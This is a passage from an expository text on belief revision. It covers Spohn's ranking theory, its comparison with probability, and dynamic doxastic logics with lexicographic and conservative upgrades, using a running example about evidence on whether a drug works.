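An agent could rearrange its plausibility order whenever it accepts a sentence A. In *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, Spohn tries two ways of doing this before he gives up on orders. The first moves every A-world above every not-A world and keeps the order within each group. Spohn objects that only the most certain information could justify this, since even the least plausible A-world now ranks above the most plausible not-A world. The change also loses information. Suppose there are three worlds, x, y and z, and A is true only in x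 and y. Agents that start with the orders x, z, y and z, x, y (most plausible first) both end with x, y, z, so the new order does not show how to undo the change.

His other proposal moves only the best A-worlds to the top and leaves the rest where they were. This is the opposite extreme, because the agent gives up A as soon as one consequence of its new beliefs turns out to be false. This change is no easier to undo. Dynamic logicians use both reorderings, which they call lexicographic upgrade and conservative upgrade.

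Spohn concludes that no single degree of firmness suits every input, so the input must specify one. He also explains that the agent cannot undo these changes because an order does not keep the gaps that worlds leave when they move. He therefore uses ranks, which keep the gaps by allowing some numbers to go unused.

### Ranks and belief

A ranking function κ (the Greek letter kappa) assigns each world its rank, with at least one world at 0. For a sentence A,

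κ(A) = the smallest κ(w) among the worlds w where A is true.

A contradiction, which is true in no world, gets the rank ∞. Two laws follow: the rank of "A or B" is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B), and at least one of A and not-A has rank 0, because some world has rank 0.

The agent believes A when κ(not-A) is greater than 0, and the value of κ(not-A) is the firmness of the belief. A rank of 0 for A is not enough, because not-A may also have rank 0, in which case the agent suspends judgement. At the start of the drug example, p has rank 2 and not-q has rank 1, so the agent believes not-p with firmness 2 and q with firmness 1.

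The minimum rule ensures that an agent who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". For such an agent, not-A and not-B both have positive ranks. The rank of "not-A or not-B", the negation of "A and B", is the smaller of the two, so it is positive too. The same argument works if belief requires a firmness above 1, or above any other number z. According to *Ranking Theory*, this freedom to choose the threshold suits the vagueness of ordinary belief, which shows when someone raises the standard by asking "Do you really believe that?"

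### Conditional ranks and Spohn's rule

The rank of B conditional on A is

κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A), provided that κ(A) is finite.

The subtraction lowers the ranks of all the A-worlds equally until the best of them is at 0. In the drug example, p has rank 3 − 0 = 3 given q and rank 2 − 1 = 1 given not-q. In either case the agent disbelieves that the drug works, but more firmly if the earlier trial was sound. Spohn therefore counts not-q as a reason for p, but an "insufficient" one because the agent still disbelieves p. A set of yes-or-no beliefs cannot represent such a reason.

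Spohn borrowed his update rule from Jeffrey. Experience gives the cells E₁, …, Eₙ of a partition new ranks r₁, …, rₙ, at least one of which is 0. The new rank of any sentence A is then

κ_new(A) = the smallest of the sums rᵢ + κ(A | Eᵢ).

The two theories match line by line:

| | Probability | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence, from its worlds | sum of their probabilities | smallest of their ranks |
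| B given A | P(A and B) / P(A) | κ(A and B) − κ(A) |
| A and B | P(A) · P(B given A) | κ(A) + κ(B given A) |
| A after an update | sum of xᵢ · P(A given Eᵢ) | smallest of rᵢ + κ(A given Eᵢ) |

Rigidity carries over, since the rule shifts all ranks within a cell by the same amount and so preserves the ranks conditional on that cell. When the input is a single sentence E, the agent gives E rank 0 and gives not-E a rank x that expresses how firmly it now believes E. Spohn illustrates firmness with the claim that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle. One might read this in a sensationalist newspaper, hear it from the Brazilian government, find it in an article by a famous zoologist in *Nature*, or go there and see the tigers. One should accept the same sentence more firmly in each successive case.

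If the agent disbelieved E before, every finite x above 0 yields the same new beliefs, the ones AGM revision prescribes. The value of x affects only how firmly the agent holds them, and thus what it will believe after the next change. Setting x at 0 makes the agent neutral about E. If the agent gives up a belief in doing so, AGM theorists call the change contraction.

*Belief Revision II* (Huber 2014) uses the rule to continue the story of Sophia, who gave up her belief in a sunny Wednesday when she heard a forecast of rain for Tuesday and Wednesday. Her initial ranks are 1 for a Wednesday without sun, 5 for a Tuesday without rain, and 7 for forecasts not always being reliable. She accepts with firmness 13 that she heard the forecast, and so comes to believe with firmness 7 that Wednesday will not be sunny. Then Tuesday turns out sunny, and she accepts with firmness 13 that it is not raining.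 As a result, she gives up her belief that forecasts are always reliable and again believes, with firmness 1, that Wednesday will be sunny. She still believes with firmness 11 that she heard the forecast correctly. AGM determines only the first of these two steps.

### The drug example in ranks

Suppose the small trial leads the agent to believe p with firmness 1. The better p-world must drop from rank 2 to 0, so both p-worlds drop by 2. The better not-p world must rise from 0 to 1, so both not-p worlds rise by 1. The audit then rules out the two not-q worlds.

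| World | Before | Shift | After the trial | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not-p and q | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| not-p and not-q | 1 | +1 | 2 | ∞ |
| p and not-q | 2 | −2 | 0 | ∞ |
| p and q | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

After the trial, the agent believes that the drug works and that the earlier trial was botched, each with firmness 1. After the audit, the two remaining worlds tie, so the agent believes neither p nor not-p. It still suspends judgement about p even if it treats the audit as fallible and accepts q with any finite firmness above 0.

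The tie arises because the small trial moved the p-worlds three grades relative to the not-p worlds, which equals the lead that not-p had among the q-worlds. If the trial's input had been firmness 2, the agent would still believe p after the audit, with firmness 1. If it had been 0, the trial would have made the agent neutral about p, and the audit would have returned it to believing not-p with firmness 1. Suspension of judgement therefore depends on the input of 1, just as 0.57 depends on the input of 0.70. Whether such an input should fix the final firmness or the size of the shift is a separate question.

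The agent can also undo the trial, which it could not do with an order alone. If it again gives p rank 2 and not-p rank 0, the four worlds return from ranks 1, 2, 0 and 1 to their original ranks of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A rank of ∞, however, is permanent under these rules, like a probability of 0. Spohn's 1988 paper reserved it for contradictions to keep every other belief open to revision.

### Where the numbers come from

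Readers may wonder what the difference between firmness 2 and firmness 3 means. In *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, Spohn (2007) admits that ranks can look arbitrary and compares them with utilities, the numbers economists use for strength of preference. Numerical utilities became acceptable only after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from preferences. Spohn and Matthias Hild similarly derive ranks from the beliefs an agent would still hold after giving up one belief and then another.

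Their method works because contraction turns a difference between ranks into a rank. Suppose an agent gives the four worlds of the drug example ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, in the order of the table. It first gives up its belief in not-p. This lowers both p-worlds by 2, so "p and not-q" goes from 2 to 0 and "p and q" from 3 to 1. The new rank of "p and q" equals the difference between the two worlds' ranks. "Not-p and not-q" also has rank 1. If the agent next gives up its belief that exactly one of p and q is true, the two worlds at rank 1 move to 0 together, and the agent has no opinion left about p or q.

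Now let the initial ranks be 0, 1, 2 and 9, which put the worlds in the same order. After the first contraction, "p and q" has rank 7. The second contraction lowers "not-p and not-q" to 0 but "p and q" only to 6, so this agent still believes that p and q are not both true. Two initial states that order the worlds identically can therefore lead to different plain beliefs after two contractions.

*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn 2008) generalizes this into a theorem. An agent's repeated contractions determine its ranks up to multiplication by a positive constant if the contractions obey certain laws. Under one of these laws, an agent that stops disbelieving two incompatible sentences must reach the same state whichever it stops disbelieving first. The theorem also assumes that for every sentence of finite rank there are at least six mutually incompatible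 ones of equal rank. The four worlds of the drug example are too few to meet this assumption.

This answers the charge that ranks have no meaning in terms of belief. Whether a real person's ranks could be measured this way is less clear, because the person would have to say what they would believe after a series of imagined retractions. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, people who only supposed something estimated probabilities less accurately than people who had learned it, so people's answers about imagined retractions may be unreliable too.

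Another interpretation treats ranks as orders of magnitude of probabilities. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, take a very small positive number ε and give a sentence rank n when its probability is of the order of εⁿ. If A has a probability of about ε² and B of about ε³, the probability of "A or B" is still about ε², because ε³ is negligible beside ε². Adding probabilities therefore corresponds to taking the minimum of ranks. Multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents, which explains the rest of the correspondence with probability.

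The probabilities in the drug example, from 0.08 to 0.56, are all of the same order of magnitude. On this interpretation all four worlds would have rank 0, and the agent would believe nothing about the drug or the earlier trial. The ranks in the example therefore describe an agent with much firmer opinions than the probabilities do. Spohn accepts the mathematical connection but does not want to use it to reduce belief to probability, because believing something would then again mean being almost certain of it.

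Possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh began and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, is closely related to ranking theory. It grades sentences from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible) and gives "A or B" the larger of the two grades. Reversing the scale, so that possibility 1 becomes rank 0 and possibility 0 becomes rank ∞, turns this into the minimum rule. *Ranking Theory* calls the two theories equivalent but adds that possibility theorists have not settled how to define conditional possibility. One proposal uses only the order of the grades. In the drug example, translating it into ranks would give q a rank of 3 conditional on p, whereas subtraction gives 1. The economist G. L. S. Shackle had worked with a similar scale of "potential surprise" since 1949. He considered the rule that adds conditional grades but rejected it.

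### Huber's consistency argument

Measurement shows what ranks mean, but not that a rational agent should have them. Huber (2007) argues that a rational agent should in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*. He first defines an agent's degree of entrenchment for A as the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert A before the agent gave up its disbelief in A. At the start of the drug example, the agent would need two such sources to give up its disbelief in p. The small trial moved p by three grades, so it counted for as much as three such sources.

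Huber proves that an agent's beliefs are and will remain consistent and closed under logical consequence if and only if its degrees of entrenchment satisfy the ranking laws and it updates them by the ranking rules. Spohn's survey uses a short derivation to show why consistency leads to the minimum rule. Suppose the agent takes "A or B" as given. It cannot consistently disbelieve both A and B, so at least one of them has conditional rank 0. By the definition of conditional rank, that sentence has the same rank as "A or B". The other sentence cannot have a lower rank, because conditional ranks are never negative. The rank of "A or B" is therefore the smaller of the ranks of A and B.

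The argument resembles the betting arguments for probability, with inconsistency in place of a sure loss. Huber justifies the goal by appealing to the further goal of having only true beliefs, and as many of them as possible. The argument is weakest on closure, because an agent that cares more about avoiding error than about having many true beliefs might accept each of a thousand claims but not their conjunction. Spohn replies that someone who believes A and believes B but not "A and B" has not grasped what "and" means. This is persuasive for two claims but less so for a thousand, and anyone who rejects closure for long conjunctions has no reason to accept Huber's conclusion.

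### The unit of rank

Contractions fix ranks only up to a constant factor, so an agent with ranks 0, 2, 4 and 6 has the same dispositions to give up beliefs as one with ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3. Spohn rejects the objection that this makes the numbers arbitrary. He argues that ranks form a ratio scale, as lengths do, and that being free to choose between feet and metres does not make lengths arbitrary.

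The reply works for a single agent, provided the agent expresses the firmness of inputs in the same unit as the ranks. If the ranks double while the small trial still produces belief with firmness 1, the q-world where p is false ends at rank 1 and the q-world where p is true ends at rank 2. After the audit, the agent then believes not-p instead of suspending judgement. Another person therefore learns little from a report of "firmness 1" unless the two people can match their scales. *Ranking Theory* acknowledges this difficulty, likens it to the problem of comparing different people's utilities, and leaves its consequences for future work.

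Probabilities can be tied to something external, namely observed frequencies. Spohn has suggested a counterpart for ranks that represent belief in a law, in which a world's rank is the number of exceptions to the law in that world. This would give the unit of rank a public meaning for beliefs in laws, but it does not obviously help with a single question such as whether a drug works.

### Many small doubts

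A proposition's rank depends only on its lowest-ranked world, not on how many worlds it contains. Suppose that 500 clinics supplied data for a trial, and that the agent disbelieves with rank 2 that any particular clinic made a recording error. By the minimum rule, "some clinic made an error" also has rank 2, so the agent believes with firmness 2 that all the data are free of errors. It would believe this just as firmly if there were only five clinics. If each clinic instead had an independent 1% chance of error, the probability that none made one would be below 1%. To keep closure, Goldszmidt and Pearl accept that many small probabilities never accumulate into a strong argument.

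Spohn compares a sentence to a racing team, which does as well as its best member. He adds that the other members matter because the best one may fall back. This happens in the drug example, where p first got its rank from the world where the earlier trial was botched. When the audit eliminated that world, p's rank depended on the other one. Ranks also add up when several independent things must all go wrong, so errors at two particular clinics together have rank 4. But neither point helps with the 500 clinics, where a single error anywhere is enough, and the agent needs probabilities for that kind of question.

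### Decisions

In the standard theory of choice, the expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If prescribing the drug is worth 5 when it works and −5 when it does not, then at a probability of 0.57 prescribing has an expected value of about 0.7, so the doctor should prescribe. After the same evidence, the ranks of p and not-p are both 0, which provides no weights for the two outcomes. Plain belief is not enough either. A doctor who believes that a drug does not work may still have good reason to try it if it is harmless and the possible benefit is large.

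In 1988, Spohn saw no way to develop a ranking counterpart of the averaging this calculation requires. By 2009 he was more hopeful, and cited a ranking version of utility theory by Giang and Shenoy, who adapted standard axioms about choices between lotteries. He also pointed out that belief directly guides at least one kind of action, sincere speech. When someone sincerely says that the drug works, we conclude that the speaker believes it, and no one has a clear probabilistic version of this principle. That is a good reason to keep belief in a theory of speech, but it doesn't explain how the doctor should choose a treatment.

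One could combine the two theories by attaching an ordinary probability function to each rank. After the audit, the doctor would then have probabilities for the two worlds at rank 0 and could use them to decide. Spohn introduced such "ranked probabilities", but he prefers to study belief and probability separately, because the combined theory again makes belief a kind of near-certainty.

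## Dynamic doxastic logic: belief as an order of plausibility

Jeffrey's rule and Spohn's rule both need a number as input. A doctor who reads about a small, noisy trial may have no such number in mind, but she can still judge some possibilities more plausible than others. For instance, she may think that if the drug does work, the earlier trial was probably botched. Dynamic doxastic logics need only comparisons of this kind.

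Dynamic doxastic logics express belief change in a formal language. Enqvist and Olsson (2011), in *Segerberg on the Paradoxes of Introspective Belief Change*, observe that theorists usually describe belief change in mathematical English and use a formal language only for the content of the beliefs. On the usual approach, "the agent believes C after revising by A" is a theorist's remark about two sets of sentences. In a dynamic doxastic logic, it is a formula that one can prove from axioms or combine with other formulas.

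### Segerberg's logic

Krister Segerberg took the form of his operators from the logic of computer programs, where [π]C means that C is true after the program π has run. In his logic, [∗A]C means that C is true after the agent has revised its beliefs by A. If Bel(C) stands for "the agent believes C", then [∗A]Bel(C) means that the agent believes C after revising by A. Similar operators represent expansion, [+A], which adds A and its consequences and removes nothing, and contraction, [−A], which gives up A. According to a principle named after Isaac Levi, revising by A amounts to giving up not-A and then adding A, so [∗A]Bel(C) is equivalent to [−not-A][+A]Bel(C).

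Leitgeb and Segerberg's main reason, in *Dynamic doxastic logic* (2007), for moving from remarks to formulas is that formulas can be nested. Bel([∗p]Bel(not-q)) means that the doctor believes that, if she came to accept that the drug works, she would believe that the earlier trial was botched. AGM revision cannot count this among her beliefs, because the language that expresses her beliefs does not include the revision operation. The new language also needs no set theory, so logicians can apply standard results about what is provable and how hard proofs are to find. Leitgeb and Segerberg concede that the two approaches do equally well when nobody needs nested statements. Their basic system does not yet allow nested statements about belief. It permits repeated revision, as in [∗p][∗q]Bel(p), but all beliefs and inputs must concern plain facts.

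Most of the axioms translate the AGM postulates one by one. Success becomes [∗A]Bel(A). The consistency postulate becomes

[∗A]Bel(contradiction) → K(not-A),

where K marks the beliefs that the agent is not prepared to revise. An agent therefore ends up with contradictory beliefs only if it has ruled out A for good. Leitgeb and Segerberg add some principles that they think AGM takes for granted. Revision changes no facts, each revision has exactly one outcome, and the unrevisable beliefs stay the same.

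The models for this logic are nested sets of worlds, which Segerberg calls onions. The innermost set contains the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs, and the agent can fall back on each larger set if it has to give up the smaller ones. At the start of the drug example, the innermost set contains only "not-p and q". The next set adds "not-p and not-q", the one after that adds "p and not-q", and the largest contains all four worlds. A formula is true or false relative to an onion, which represents the agent's state of mind, and a world, which represents the facts.

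After revision by A, the most plausible A-worlds become the new innermost set, as with Grove's spheres. Segerberg also requires the result to be a whole onion, so that the agent can revise again. But his conditions determine only the innermost set and the total set of worlds, not the layers in between.

After revision by p, the innermost set contains only "p and not-q", and the other three worlds can follow in any of 13 orders, counting ties. If the agent then revises by q, five of these orders lead it to believe p, five lead it to believe not-p, and three leave it undecided. Leitgeb and Segerberg report that their system is complete, meaning that a formula is provable exactly when it is true in all models of this kind. The description of the doctor's initial beliefs is therefore not enough to prove either [∗p][∗q]Bel(p) or [∗p][∗q]Bel(not-p). Leitgeb and Segerberg admit that their models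 have "nothing interesting to say" about repeated revision beyond what basic AGM already implies.

This openness was deliberate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, [∗A] in dynamic doxastic logic can stand either for revision by some strategy that the logic does not describe, as in AGM, or for a definite procedure that turns one model into another. Segerberg worked on both. *Irrevocable Belief Revision in Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (Segerberg 1998) presents a kind of revision that covers repeated changes and captures some features of reasoning from suppositions. An agent goes on believing what it has accepted irrevocably, whatever it learns later. That would suit the audit but is far too strong for the small trial.

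### Conditional belief and hard information

Van Benthem gives each kind of change its own operator and defines its effect on the plausibility order. He writes conditional belief as Bel(C | A), which is true when C holds in all the most plausible A-worlds. Plain belief, Bel(C), is the special case in which A is a tautology. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, note that conditional belief cannot be defined in terms of plain belief. Two agents can have the same most plausible worlds, and so the same plain beliefs, but order the remaining worlds differently.

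The simplest change is an announcement of hard information. [!A]C means that, if A is true, C is true once the agent has deleted every world where A is false. When A and C are about plain facts, the following equivalence holds:

[!A]Bel(C) ↔ (A → Bel(C | A)).

Such an equivalence is called a reduction axiom. Its left side describes beliefs after a change, and its right side describes only beliefs before it. At the start of the drug example, Bel(not-q | p) holds, so if p is true, announcing p leads the doctor to believe not-q.

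Conditional belief is essential here. In simpler models, an agent has only a set of worlds it considers possible, with no order among the rest. If a true announcement contradicts the agent's beliefs, the announcement deletes every world in that set. The agent then believes every sentence, because no world remains in the set in which a sentence could be false. With a plausibility order, the agent can instead believe what is true in the most plausible of the remaining worlds.

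The logic also needs an axiom for conditional beliefs after an announcement. For factual sentences it is

[!A]Bel(C | D) ↔ (A → Bel(C | A and D)).

Without this axiom, one could calculate the agent's beliefs after one announcement but not after two, because the second calculation needs the conditional beliefs the agent holds after the first announcement. Van Benthem concludes that AGM, whose postulates are about acquiring plain beliefs, must also cover conditional beliefs if it is to handle repeated change.

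### Two ways to take soft information

Van Benthem's logic has operators for the two reorderings that Spohn tried and rejected. Lexicographic upgrade, [⇑A], moves all A-worlds to the top, while conservative upgrade, [↑A], moves only the best A-worlds there. Van Benthem compares the first to a revolution in which the underclass becomes the upper class, and the second to a ruling class that co-opts only the leaders of the underclass.

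Fiutek (2013), in *Playing with Knowledge and Belief*, illustrates the difference between lexicographic and conservative upgrades with a die that has landed on 4 where the agent cannot see it. The agent finds 3 most plausible, then 5, then 1 and 2 equally, then 4 and 6 equally. It then hears that the number is even. Both upgrades make 2 the most plausible number, but the lexicographic upgrade puts 4 and 6 next, while the conservative one puts 3 next. If the agent then learns for certain that the number is not 2, it still believes that the number is even after the lexicographic upgrade, but goes back to believing that it is 3 after the conservative one.

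For the drug example, the two upgrades with p give these orders:

| Place | At the start | After lexicographic upgrade | After conservative upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | not-p and q | p and not-q | p and not-q |
| second | not-p and not-q | p and q | not-p and q |
| third | p and not-q | not-p and q | not-p and not-q |
| last | p and q | not-p and not-q | p and q |

In both cases the doctor now believes that the drug works and that the earlier trial was botched. The audit then deletes the two not-q worlds. After the lexicographic upgrade, "p and q" is the more plausible of the remaining worlds, so she still believes that the drug works. After the conservative upgrade, "not-p and q" is more plausible, so she returns to her original belief that it does not. By comparison, Jeffrey's rule gave p a probability of 0.57, and the ranks produced a tie.

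Fiutek associates the lexicographic upgrade with a fallible but highly trustworthy source and the conservative upgrade with a weakly trustworthy one. On that reading, the doctor should apply a conservative upgrade after reading about the small trial, and she then holds her original belief about the drug after the audit. But even a conservative upgrade makes her believe p as soon as she has read about the trial. An agent that takes weak evidence seriously should often become less sure of its old belief without adopting the opposite one, but neither upgrade can represent this.

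The choice of upgrade also affects how well a true belief withstands further true information. Suppose the drug works, and the earlier trial was sound but found no effect by bad luck. After the conservative upgrade, the doctor rightly believes p. The audit then gives her true information that leads her to believe, falsely, that the drug does not work. Van Benthem and Smets call a belief safe if it holds in every world that is at least as plausible as the actual one. Hard information about the facts cannot overturn such a belief. A lexicographic upgrade with p places every p-world above every not-p world, so the doctor's belief in p is safe whenever p is true. After a conservative upgrade, her belief is certain to be safe only if the actual world is among those that moved to the top.

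A lexicographic upgrade protects a mistaken belief in the same way. If the drug is useless and the earlier trial was sound, the audit corrects the doctor's belief after a conservative upgrade but not after a lexicographic one. A lexicographic upgrade is a poor response to a small, noisy trial, because afterwards no hard information compatible with p can make her give up her belief in p.

### The reduction axiom for lexicographic upgrade

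Let Poss(A) mean that A is true in at least one world of the model. For factual sentences, the axiom for belief after a lexicographic upgrade is

[⇑A]Bel(C | D) ↔ (Poss(A and D) and Bel(C | A and D)) or (not-Poss(A and D) and Bel(C | D)).

The left side means that, after the upgrade with A, C is true in all the best D-worlds. The right side distinguishes two cases:

- Poss(A and D): some D-worlds are also A-worlds. The upgrade puts these above all other D-worlds and does not change their order among themselves. The best D-worlds after the upgrade are therefore the worlds that were the best "A and D" worlds before it, and the agent believes C given D exactly when it previously believed C given "A and D".
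- not-Poss(A and D): no D-world is an A-world. The upgrade does not change the order among the D-worlds, so the agent believes C given D exactly when it did before.

For plain beliefs, D is a tautology and the axiom simplifies. If A is possible, the agent believes C after the upgrade exactly when it previously believed C given A.

The general version also covers sentences about the agent's own beliefs:

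[⇑A]Bel(C | D) ↔ (Poss(A and [⇑A]D) and Bel([⇑A]C | A and [⇑A]D)) or (not-Poss(A and [⇑A]D) and Bel([⇑A]C | [⇑A]D)).

The right side has [⇑A]C and [⇑A]D because the upgrade can change whether C and D are true. The left side concerns worlds where C is true after the upgrade, and [⇑A]C picks out the same worlds in the original model.

The axiom needs "not-Poss", as the drug example shows. Without it, the doctor's initial belief in not-p would be enough to make the right side true for C = not-p, so the axiom would imply that she still believes not-p after an upgrade with p. Van Benthem omits "not-Poss" and says in a note that it is unnecessary, but Van Benthem and Smets give the corrected version.

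The axiom makes it possible to prove the result of the drug example instead of reading it off the table. The formula [⇑p][!q]Bel(p) means that the doctor believes p after the small trial and the audit. By the axiom for announcements, it is equivalent to [⇑p](q → Bel(p | q)). Upgrades do not change facts, so this is equivalent to q → [⇑p]Bel(p | q). The axiom for lexicographic upgrade then gives

q → ((Poss(p and q) and Bel(p | p and q)) or (not-Poss(p and q) and Bel(p | q))).

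Bel(p | p and q) is always true, so Poss(p and q) alone guarantees that the doctor ends up believing p. The proof does not use her initial order, so she would believe p after the audit however implausible she found "p and q".

The axiom for conservative upgrade has a different condition. For factual sentences it is

[↑A]Bel(C | D) ↔ (Bel(not-D | A) and Bel(C | D)) or (not-Bel(not-D | A) and Bel(C | A and D)).

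If D is false in all the best A-worlds, none of the worlds that move to the top are D-worlds, so the agent's beliefs given D stay the same. Otherwise, the best "A and D" worlds become the best D-worlds. The doctor initially believes not-q given p, and not-p given q. By the axiom, she still believes not-p given q after a conservative upgrade with p, so the audit restores her belief in not-p. Here the result does depend on her initial order.

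Van Benthem also suggests that, for compatible factual sentences, two conservative upgrades in a row lead to the same beliefs as one upgrade with their conjunction. The drug example is a counterexample. If the doctor treats the audit as soft and upgrades conservatively with p and then with q, the "not-p and q" world ends up on top, whereas a single conservative upgrade with "p and q" puts the "p and q" world on top. The suggestion is correct when some of the best p-worlds are also q-worlds.

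### Completeness and decidability

Van Benthem proves that the logic of each upgrade is complete, meaning that every formula true in all models has a proof. He starts with any complete set of axioms for conditional belief without upgrades, then adds the reduction axiom for belief and three simple ones: upgrades do not change atomic facts, and one can move them inside "not" and "and". The completeness proof is short because these added axioms let one eliminate the upgrades. Starting from the innermost operator, one replaces each statement about beliefs after a change with one about beliefs before it, until no upgrades remain and the original axioms suffice.

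The same translation makes the logic decidable, because a procedure already exists for checking whether any formula about conditional belief is valid. A computer can therefore determine whether a description of an agent's initial beliefs implies any given statement in this language about what the agent believes after a finite series of upgrades.

Translation can make a formula exponentially longer, although in the logic of knowledge and announcements this does not make deciding validity any harder in principle. Loops are a more serious problem. Van Benthem reports that if the language for announcements also includes instructions such as "keep announcing A until C is true", the logic no longer has a decision procedure, or even a complete set of axioms.

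Another theorem connects the axioms with Segerberg's more abstract approach. Van Benthem considers an arbitrary operation that reorders worlds and asks what each axiom requires of it. The success axiom requires only that the best worlds after a change with A are A-worlds. Under a stronger principle, the agent believes C after the change exactly when it previously believed C given A. This principle determines which worlds are best, but not how the others are ordered. The reduction axiom for lexicographic upgrade fixes the entire order, because lexicographic upgrade is the only operation that satisfies it for all propositions.

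The two approaches are therefore compatible. Van Benthem's *Two Logical Faces of Belief Revision* (2012) uses this method to put them in a single setting. Fiutek works in the other direction, defining announcement, lexicographic upgrade and conservative upgrade as particular relations between Segerberg's onions.

### The Darwiche–Pearl conditions

One might hope for general principles that restrict repeated revision without prescribing a single policy. Darwiche and Pearl proposed four such conditions. In terms of the plausibility order, they require the following of a revision by A:

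- It does not change the order among A-worlds.
- It does not change the order among not-A worlds.
- If an A-world was more plausible than a not-A world, it still is.
- If an A-world was at least as plausible as a not-A world, it still is.

Each condition has a counterpart for yes-or-no beliefs. Because of the condition on A-worlds, an agent that first accepts "the drug works" and then "the drug works and the earlier trial was sound" ends up with the same beliefs as if it had received only the second, more specific statement. The last two conditions prevent evidence for A from making A less plausible relative to the alternatives.

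The condition on not-A worlds is harder to accept. Suppose a report claims that a drug works and has mild side effects. An agent accepts the whole claim and then learns that the drug does not work. The condition requires the agent to have the same beliefs as if it had never seen the report, even about the side effects. This is reasonable if the error discredits the report, but the two claims may have come from separate and equally careful studies.

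Both upgrades satisfy all four conditions because they never change the order within either group or lower an A-world relative to a not-A world. They can still disagree in the drug example. Once the audit has established q, only "p and q" and "not-p and q" remain, and "not-p and q" was initially more plausible. Under the conditions, a p-world that starts level with a not-p world stays at least level, and one that starts ahead stays ahead. But the conditions do not determine how far evidence for p should move a p-world that starts behind. The lexicographic upgrade moves "p and q" ahead, the conservative upgrade leaves it behind, and Spohn's rule with a firmness of 1, which also satisfies the conditions, brings it level. An agent that accepts AGM and all four conditions may therefore believe p, believe not-p or suspend judgement after the audit.

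### Sentences about one's own beliefs

A colleague might tell the doctor, "The drug works, and you don't believe it." Sentences of this form are called Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. This one may well be true when the colleague says it, but it becomes false once the doctor accepts it.

Let M be "p, and the doctor does not believe p". At the start she believes not-p, so in every world she does not believe p, and M is true in exactly the two p-worlds. A lexicographic upgrade with M therefore has the same effect as one with p. Afterwards she believes p, which makes M false in every world, so she believes M is false. [⇑M]Bel(M) is therefore false, and the success postulate fails even though she has carried out the upgrade correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which someone tells you, "You don't know that I play cello." If the speaker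 repeats the sentence, you can object that you have just been told.

The problem does not depend on how the agent reorders worlds. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz studied belief change in introspective agents, which are aware of their own beliefs, and Fiutek proves that their theory conflicts with success. Suppose an agent has no opinion about p, but would believe that it believed p if it did believe p. M is compatible with the agent's beliefs, so under AGM it simply adds M to them. It now believes p, and therefore believes that it believes p. If success also held, the agent would believe M, and hence that it does not believe p. Its beliefs would then be contradictory, even though M was compatible with its original beliefs.

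Lindström and Rabinowicz propose keeping the postulate but reading it differently. On their reading, "you do not believe p" refers to the agent's beliefs before the revision, even when it occurs after a revision operator. The doctor can then consistently believe that the drug works and that she did not believe this a moment ago. Fiutek agrees with the diagnosis but objects to the new reading, because a formula that begins with [∗A] should describe the situation after the change.

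Segerberg usually avoids the problem by allowing only factual inputs. In one paper he allows others and keeps success as an axiom, but Fiutek shows that the axiom is not valid in Segerberg's models. Baltag, Fiutek and Smets conclude in *DDL as an "Internalization" of Dynamic Belief Revision* (2014) that a logic with unrestricted inputs must give up success for beliefs after a change. This seems the best solution, because it keeps the ordinary meaning of the operators and loses little. Success still holds for factual sentences that are possible, and Bel(M | M) is always true, since M is true in all the best M-worlds as the agent now orders them. Conditional belief represents what the agent now thinks on the assumption that M is true, which can differ from what it will think after being told M.

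The same distinction helps with an older problem about conditionals. Following a remark by F. P. Ramsey in 1929, Peter Gärdenfors formulated the Ramsey test, which says that an agent accepts "if A, then C" exactly when it would believe C after revising by A. In 1986 he proved that, if such conditionals are themselves among an agent's beliefs, the test is inconsistent with the AGM postulates in all but trivial cases. Van Benthem and Smets explain that the conflict arises because the test treats assumptions about one's own conditional beliefs like assumptions about facts. An introspective agent already knows its conditional beliefs, so it cannot accept an assumption that contradicts them. The reduction axiom for announcements is a version of the test that remains valid for factual sentences.

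### Are there too many policies?

Lexicographic and conservative upgrade are two of many policies, and the philosopher Hans Rott has described 27 operations for repeated belief change. In the drug example, a single logic with both operators can prove that the doctor believes p if she upgrades lexicographically and not-p if she upgrades conservatively. One might object that such a theory is empty, since an agent can justify either belief by choosing a suitable policy.

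Van Benthem replies that variety does not show that belief revision lies outside logic. Agents with limited memory or reasoning power also differ in the inferences they draw and in how they process hard information. The reduction axiom for belief also shows what an agent commits itself to by adopting a policy. This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, because an agent that adopts lexicographic upgrade must accept every theorem about it, including the unwelcome one that its initial order makes no difference to its belief in p after the audit. The comparison with limited agents is less convincing, because two agents with perfect memory, unlimited reasoning power, the same initial order and the same evidence can still disagree about the drug.

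Van Benthem and Fenrong Liu also found a mechanical procedure that produces a complete set of reduction axioms for any policy definable from the old order with a few basic programming operations. Van Benthem and Smets apply it to a weaker change called a suggestion, which only removes the agent's preferences for not-A worlds over A-worlds. In the drug example, a suggestion of p leaves "not-p and q" and "p and not-q" as two best worlds that the doctor cannot compare, so she suspends judgement about p, both before and after the audit. Suspending judgement is a more believable response to a small trial than believing p at once, but it requires allowing orders in which some worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor level with others.

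Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets have proposed a single policy, priority update, for all evidence. The agent ranks the signals it might have received from most to least plausible, then pairs each world with the signals possible there. In the new order, pairs with more plausible signals come first, and the old order of worlds decides between pairs whose signals are equally plausible. A lexicographic upgrade with p uses two signals, a more plausible one that is possible only in p-worlds and a less plausible one that is possible only in not-p worlds. Other upgrades use other signals. Van Benthem and Smets admit that this can be artificial, since a conservative upgrade needs a signal that is possible only in the best p-worlds.

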